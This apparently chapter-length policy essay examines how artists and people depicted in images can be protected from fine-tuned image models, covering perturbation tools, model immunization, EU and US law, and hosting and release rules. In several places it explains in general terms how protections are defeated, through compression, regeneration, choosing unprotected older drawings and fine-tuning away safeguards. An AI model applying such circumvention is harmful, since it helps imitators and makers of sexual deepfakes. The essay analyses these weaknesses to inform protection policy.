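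That difficulty may matter to people who can't train a model themselves. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for generated pictures on the forum, only 62 of which received a reply with a picture or other material. The true number of such replies is probably higher, because an automatic classifier did the labelling and some users moved to private channels. Even so, many people who wanted a fake evidently didn't get one from a stranger, and some may have learned to make it instead. Of the 71 named users who started posting generated pictures during the study, 40 had earlier been in contact with someone who taught or shared tools.

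If a site blocks a model before publication, nobody can download and copy it from that site. Hawkins and colleagues cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and they found no models there designed for photorealistic pictures of children. Wang and colleagues later searched eight sites, covering both drawn and realistic styles, and classified 1,105 models under minors in sexual contexts. Screening by one site doesn't prevent people from sharing a model on other sites or dark-web forums.

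### Old models that still work

Removing a fine-tuned model also leaves its base model available, so anyone with the training pictures can make a replacement. Many people are content with old base models. Of the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' collection with a listed base model, more than a fifth used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which date from 2022, and well over half used Illustrious or Pony, two descendants of the 2023 model SDXL. Some of these fine-tunes are also old, since the collection goes back to October 2022, but the figures show how much people can do without downloading a newer, protected model.

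Protected releases might eventually reduce misuse, because old unprotected models become less attractive as newer ones get better. The rapid adoption of Flux suggests that users switch when the improvement is large enough. However, every attractive new model would need protection, since users could otherwise switch to an unprotected one.

### Why prevented harm is hard to count

A sharing site contains only the models that people succeeded in training and chose to upload. If a protection works, the maker usually gets a bad model and deletes it. A site where 800 models of real people appeared in a month would therefore look the same whether people had made 800 attempts, all successful, or 1,600 attempts, half of which the protection stopped.

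Comparing uploads from month to month doesn't solve this, because other things change too. A rise might come from a better base model, a popular tutorial or a new site, and a fall might come from removals. None of the surveys of sharing sites and forums compares people who tried to fine-tune a protected model with similar people who tried to fine-tune an unprotected one.

Harmful pictures can also be made without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a sample of their models and used an AI judge to score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07 on harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned models averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. In Medeiros and colleagues' forum data, Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers, came up slightly more often than Stable Diffusion. Blocking fine-tuning would leave some of these uses untouched, although a model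 that wasn't trained on a private person's face would still need a source for it.

Researchers could study data-level protection better with a randomised trial. They could offer a tool to a random half of a group of willing artists, then count the imitations of each half's work over the following years. They would need many artists, because most artists will never learn of a particular imitation, and the researchers would have to recognise a style that the imitator doesn't name. A randomised trial of weight-level protection is harder to imagine, since a published model is available to everyone at once. Ida can't run such a trial on herself, because if no fake covers in her style appear this year, the perturbation may have worked or nobody may have tried.

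## Who is responsible for protection at each stage

Zheng and Yeh presented IMMA partly as a way to change who does the work of protection. They wrote that perturbation puts the burden of enforcement on content creators, because artists have to treat every picture before posting it. Immunization moves that burden to whoever releases the model. This seems fair, because an artist like Ida earns nothing from the company's model, while the company chose to publish it and employs the engineers who could protect it.

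Whoever protects a picture or model has to be able to afford the protection, know what needs protecting, and control the point where protection can fail. Several parties handle the picture or the model between Ida's desk and the fake book cover, and each has only some of that knowledge and control.

### From the drawing to the fake

| Party | What it can do | What it must know | Who pays | What undoes its work |
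|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author or person depicted | Perturb pictures, reserve rights or post less | Which models and processing to prepare for | The author, in time and image quality | A small set of clean copies |
| Site that publishes the work | Perturb uploads, block crawlers, pass on opt-outs | Which users want protection | The site | Copies posted elsewhere |
| Dataset builder | Leave out works or whole subjects | What each file shows and who made it | The builder, in computing and lost data | A fine-tuner who supplies the missing pictures |
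| Model releaser | Filter, immunize, test, delay or restrict release | Which concepts to block | The releaser, and honest users if the model gets worse | An older or rival model |
| Hosting site | Reject or remove fine-tuned models | What a file is for | The site | Another host, or copies already downloaded |
| Fine-tuner | Ask for consent, check the data or decline to train | Whether the author or person agrees | The fine-tuner | Anyone else who trains the same model |
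| Deployer | Check prompts, outputs and consent | Who appears in the picture | The deployer | A user who runs the model at home |

Only the fine-tuner always knows what the training is for, and a malicious one does not want to prevent it. Parties at earlier stages have to guess what the fine-tuner will do, and those at later stages have to infer what was done from a file, a prompt or a picture.

The publishing site could do more than the burden argument assumes. Ida has to protect her drawings before she uploads them, and the site may then compress and resize them, which weakens the perturbation. If the site protected the drawings itself, it could resize them first and perturb them afterwards. At PDM's speed of about one second per picture, a site receiving a million pictures a day would need about twelve graphics cards running continuously. A large company could afford that, and it would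 protect people who have never heard of Glaze. However, users would have to accept visible changes to their pictures, attackers would have more reason to defeat a single tool used so widely, and regeneration would still remove most of the effect.

### Fifty protected drawings and 150 clean ones

Marta, another invented illustrator, has 150 unprotected drawings online. Over the next year she posts 50 more and protects each new one, which would take about six hours in total on an ordinary processor with the original version of Glaze.

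If a stranger trains on all 200 pictures, a quarter of them carry a perturbation, and Glaze still did well at that proportion in its developers' survey. If he picks 20 at random, he can expect about five protected ones, and his chance of getting none is about 0.2%.

But he has no reason to pick at random. Upload dates are usually public, so he can take 20 drawings from before Marta started using Glaze. Her 150 older drawings are enough for seven separate sets of that size. If she adds 50 protected drawings a year, half of her online work will be protected after three years, but the 150 clean drawings will still be online. The share of her work that she has protected is therefore a poor measure of her safety, since the stranger needs only 20 clean drawings.

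She could replace the old files on her own site with protected versions. That might stop someone who looks only there, but it wouldn't affect copies on clients' websites or in existing datasets. Protecting her new drawings helps most if her style is changing, because the old ones then become a poorer guide to her current work.

### The releaser's list

If the company takes over protection, it needs a list of the styles and people to protect. IMMA took six minutes per concept, so immunizing a model against imitation of 10,000 illustrators would take 1,000 hours on one data-centre graphics card, a trivial expense for a company that trains image models. Damage to the model is a much larger obstacle. Protecting even one object made IMMA's models worse at others, and MIMA was tested on no more than three concepts.

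Compiling the list is difficult too. The company may think of Van Gogh without being asked, but Ida would have to hear about the model before its release, find the right form and send in some drawings, then do the same for every other company. She would again carry part of the burden that IMMA was supposed to lift. A private person worried about fake pornography would have to send photographs of her face to companies she has never dealt with, to prevent something that may never happen, and most people would probably not do it.

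A list also creates disputes. If two illustrators have similar styles, protecting one could make it harder to fine-tune the model on the other's work, even if she wants her collaborators to do so.

If five companies release equally good image models and four immunize theirs against Ida's style, the stranger will use the fifth. A perturbation stays in the drawing whichever model the stranger chooses, though it may not work on all five. If immunization lowered the quality of the four models, their companies would also lose users to the fifth. A company acting alone therefore has little to gain from immunization, which is a reason to consider a common rule.

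Zheng and Yeh are right that releasers can more easily provide the computing and expertise. But releasers depend on artists to know whom to protect, and the protection matters only if their competitors protect their models too.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act applies to models available in the EU, wherever the developer is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that uses a genuinely free and open-source licence may skip the documentation but not the copyright policy or the summary. The Commission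 has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of these general duties requires a model to resist fine-tuning. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, and open models are not exempt. Providers must test these models, including under attack, and reduce the risks they find. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code comes closest to requiring tamper resistance, because it calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure and lists fine-tuning attacks as an example. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its suggested safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and opening access in phases.

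*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025, unofficial online edition) also requires signatories to protect the weights of these models from theft, but only until they publish them. The exception makes sense because anyone can download published weights. Most image models that people use to imitate artists are probably well below the threshold for systemic risk, so these stricter duties wouldn't help Ida.

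### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a provider's duties, but only if the change is very large. The European Commission sets the threshold for the computing used in the modification at one-third of that used to train the original model. If the original figure is not public, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

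Suppose the stranger's graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fifteen minutes of LoRA training then uses

$$15 \times 60 \times 10^{14} = 9 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. To reach one-third of 10²³, he would have to run the card for more than ten years. Even then, he would have to document only his own modification and the data he used for it.

The threshold depends on how much computing a modification takes, and harmful modifications can take very little. It rightly exempts a photographer who wants better pictures of cows, but also someone making a sexual LoRA of a classmate. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, no plausible reading would make every hobbyist who trains a LoRA the provider of a general-purpose model.

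### Copyright and opt-outs

Copyright protects particular works, not a style, so the fake cover may not infringe it, although copying Ida's drawings to train on them might. EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder hasn't expressly reserved that use. Ida can reserve it in machine-readable form, which costs her almost nothing and leaves her drawings unchanged.

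The Code's copyright chapter, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, turns this into commitments for companies that sign it. Their web crawlers must follow each site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may collect. Signatories must also respect other widely adopted opt-outs, including those in image metadata. They commit to technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training works, and to a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. An open model's documentation must warn users that infringing uses are prohibited.

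An opt-out that companies obey could keep Ida's drawings out of the original training set more reliably than a perturbation could. But the Code's commitments don't bind the stranger who saves 20 drawings by hand, because the stranger hasn't signed it.

### Is a perturbation a legal lock?

Copyright law also prohibits breaking some technical barriers. If a perturbation counted as one, Ida might have a claim against someone who removed it, even if it was easy to remove.

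The Code's signatories promise not to circumvent "effective technological measures" when they crawl the web. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter gives paywalls and subscription barriers as examples and doesn't mention perturbations. The term comes from Article 6(3) of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive, which covers technology designed to prevent or restrict acts that the rightsholder hasn't authorised. A measure is "effective" if it lets the rightsholder control use of the work through an access control or a protection process that achieves its purpose. Encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work" can qualify.

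Ida could argue that a perturbation transforms the work and exists only to restrict unauthorised use. But anyone can still open, save and print the drawing, and even train a model on it. The perturbation mainly prevents others from imitating her style well, and imitating it may not require her permission.

Its weak performance also counts against it. A measure doesn't have to be unbreakable to be protected, since otherwise nobody could commit the offence of breaking one. But it is hard to say that Ida controls the use of a drawing if ordinary compression removes the barrier. The directive also requires the person to have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were circumventing a measure. A stranger whose training software automatically resizes every picture might not know about the perturbation. Ida's best case would be against someone who read on her site that the drawings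 were protected and then ran a program made to remove Glaze.

US law seems less favourable. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits breaking a measure that controls access to a work, meaning one that requires a password, key or similar process authorised by the owner. A perturbation probably doesn't qualify, because the drawing still opens in any browser. The section also covers measures that protect the owner's rights, such as the right to copy, but for these it prohibits only making and supplying circumvention tools. A product sold as a Glaze remover might count as such a tool if a court accepted that a perturbation limits copying. A general image generator would not, because it has too many other uses, even though it can regenerate a protected picture.

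A ruling in artists' favour might also discourage researchers such as Hönig and colleagues from publishing the code they use to test protections, since that code could count as an illegal tool. Artists would then have to rely more on the developers' own results.

### Rules on sexual images

People whose faces appear in fake pornography have gained stronger legal protection than artists. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

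A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. The prohibition also covers a system made for other purposes if its design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider has failed to take reasonable and adequate precautions.

The releaser's responsibility for an open-weight model depends largely on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification, a term the new article doesn't define. Training a LoRA takes about 15 minutes and little skill, which suggests that it isn't significant, but it also adds new data and abilities to the model, which suggests that it is. If fine-tuning counts as significant, the releaser is responsible only for what people can get from the published model without it. Otherwise, the releaser has to consider what the model will do after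 fine-tuning, and some kind of weight-level protection begins to look legally necessary.

Under the regulation's recitals, which explain its aims, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. None of these reliably works once someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it. A releaser could argue that no tamper-resistant method yet works well enough to count as state of the art, and the independent tests would support that argument.

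If people find a way around the precautions, the provider also has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. The recitals mention open-source releases here, so lawmakers evidently knew a publisher can't recall a model.

Two definitions in the AI Act may narrow the prohibition further. The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system, so it is uncertain whether the prohibition covers a bare file of weights or a LoRA. The prohibition on using such systems applies to "deployers", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes fakes of his neighbour at home may therefore not be breaking the Act, though he may well be committing a crime under national law.

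The UK has concentrated on tools made for abuse. Under the Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A LoRA trained on photographs of a known victim would fit that description even if nobody had used it yet. Stable Diffusion would not, because its developers made it for other purposes.

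The NO FAKES Act, a US bill that senators reintroduced in April 2025, takes a similar approach to digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. It would create liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of a specific person, which could cover a LoRA of one actress but not a general image model. Both bills put responsibility on the fine-tuner and the distributor. The EU's prohibition may go further by making the provider of an ordinary system responsible for what others can easily do with it.

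### What hosting sites have to do

A hosting site is in a good position to act because it can see a fine-tuned model before other people download it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls distribution platforms the natural point for controlling access, such as by checking users' identities and monitoring use. It also notes that a model's restrictions don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version. For example, a licence that forbids sexual deepfakes may be missing from the page where people download the LoRA.

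Sites' rules range from Civitai's ban on all models of real people to no rules on the archive that copied many of Civitai's models. Civitai's ban is easier to enforce than its earlier ban on sexual depictions because moderators only have to recognise that a model depicts a real person, not guess what users will do with it. But the ban also removes harmless models, such as one an actor might have approved.

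Hosts have lighter legal duties than people who make abusive tools. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, but it has no general duty to search for such content. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule applies to images, and a LoRA is a set of numbers, so a victim could have a fake removed while the LoRA that produced it stayed online.

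### Deciding what to release

Some proposals would have the releaser decide whether and how to release a model before anyone hosts it. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers place each model in one of three zones. They can publish a green model's weights if the risk remains acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. They release a yellow model in stages or restrict access to it, for example to approved researchers, and they suspend the release of a red one. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, other parties have to limit the damage.

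The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through the developer's servers, and publication of the weights had to wait for safety evaluations. Z.AI released the model and co-wrote the framework, so this isn't independent evidence that the approach works. But staging has a clear advantage over altering the weights, because the developer can still decide not to publish them.

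Özcan and colleagues also propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. They point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Licences don't solve this problem. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

Neither proposal helps Ida much, because both concern the most capable general models and dangers such as biological weapons, while someone can imitate her with an image model from 2022. They also leave open who is responsible for a model that several people have changed in turn. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified in many stages, sometimes in different countries, which makes it harder to assign blame. If one person removes a model's safeguards, a second adds a LoRA and a third sells the pictures, each can blame the other two.

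### Should the law require tamper resistance?

There is a good case for making tamper resistance the releaser's duty. The releaser is the last party that can change every copy of the model at once. It also benefits from the release, while most of the people harmed have no say in it. A rule that applied to all releasers would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company. Tamper resistance might also reduce accidental damage to safeguards, even if it fails against a determined attacker.

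The main practical objection to an official test is that nobody knows how to set the pass mark. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are, as happened with several protections that independent testers later broke. A company could pass the test and still release a model that a hobbyist can retrain. If regulators made the test hard enough to prevent this, perhaps no current method would pass, and the rule would effectively ban releasing the weights of the models it covered. Such a ban would hurt people who use open models to study AI safety, process private data on their own computers or serve languages that large companies neglect.

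Protection can also make a model worse for honest users, and a new rule can't affect models people have already downloaded. The case for a duty is strongest for child abuse images, but immunization normally requires examples of what it should block, and a company generally can't lawfully hold such images. The European Union leaves room for testing systems against its new prohibition where national law provides a defence, but that is narrower than permission to train on the material.

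A duty to test models would be easier to justify than a duty to make them resist harmful fine-tuning. Before publishing a model, the releaser would have to fine-tune it as a capable attacker might, report the worst result and explain why it is acceptable. OpenAI did much of this with gpt-oss, and the framework treats worst-case testing as a necessary step. The releaser would pay for the testing and wouldn't need a protection method that doesn't yet exist. If the risk is biological weapons or hacking, the result could change the decision to publish. It would change very little for Ida, because the company already knows that its model can learn an illustrator's style from 20 drawings.
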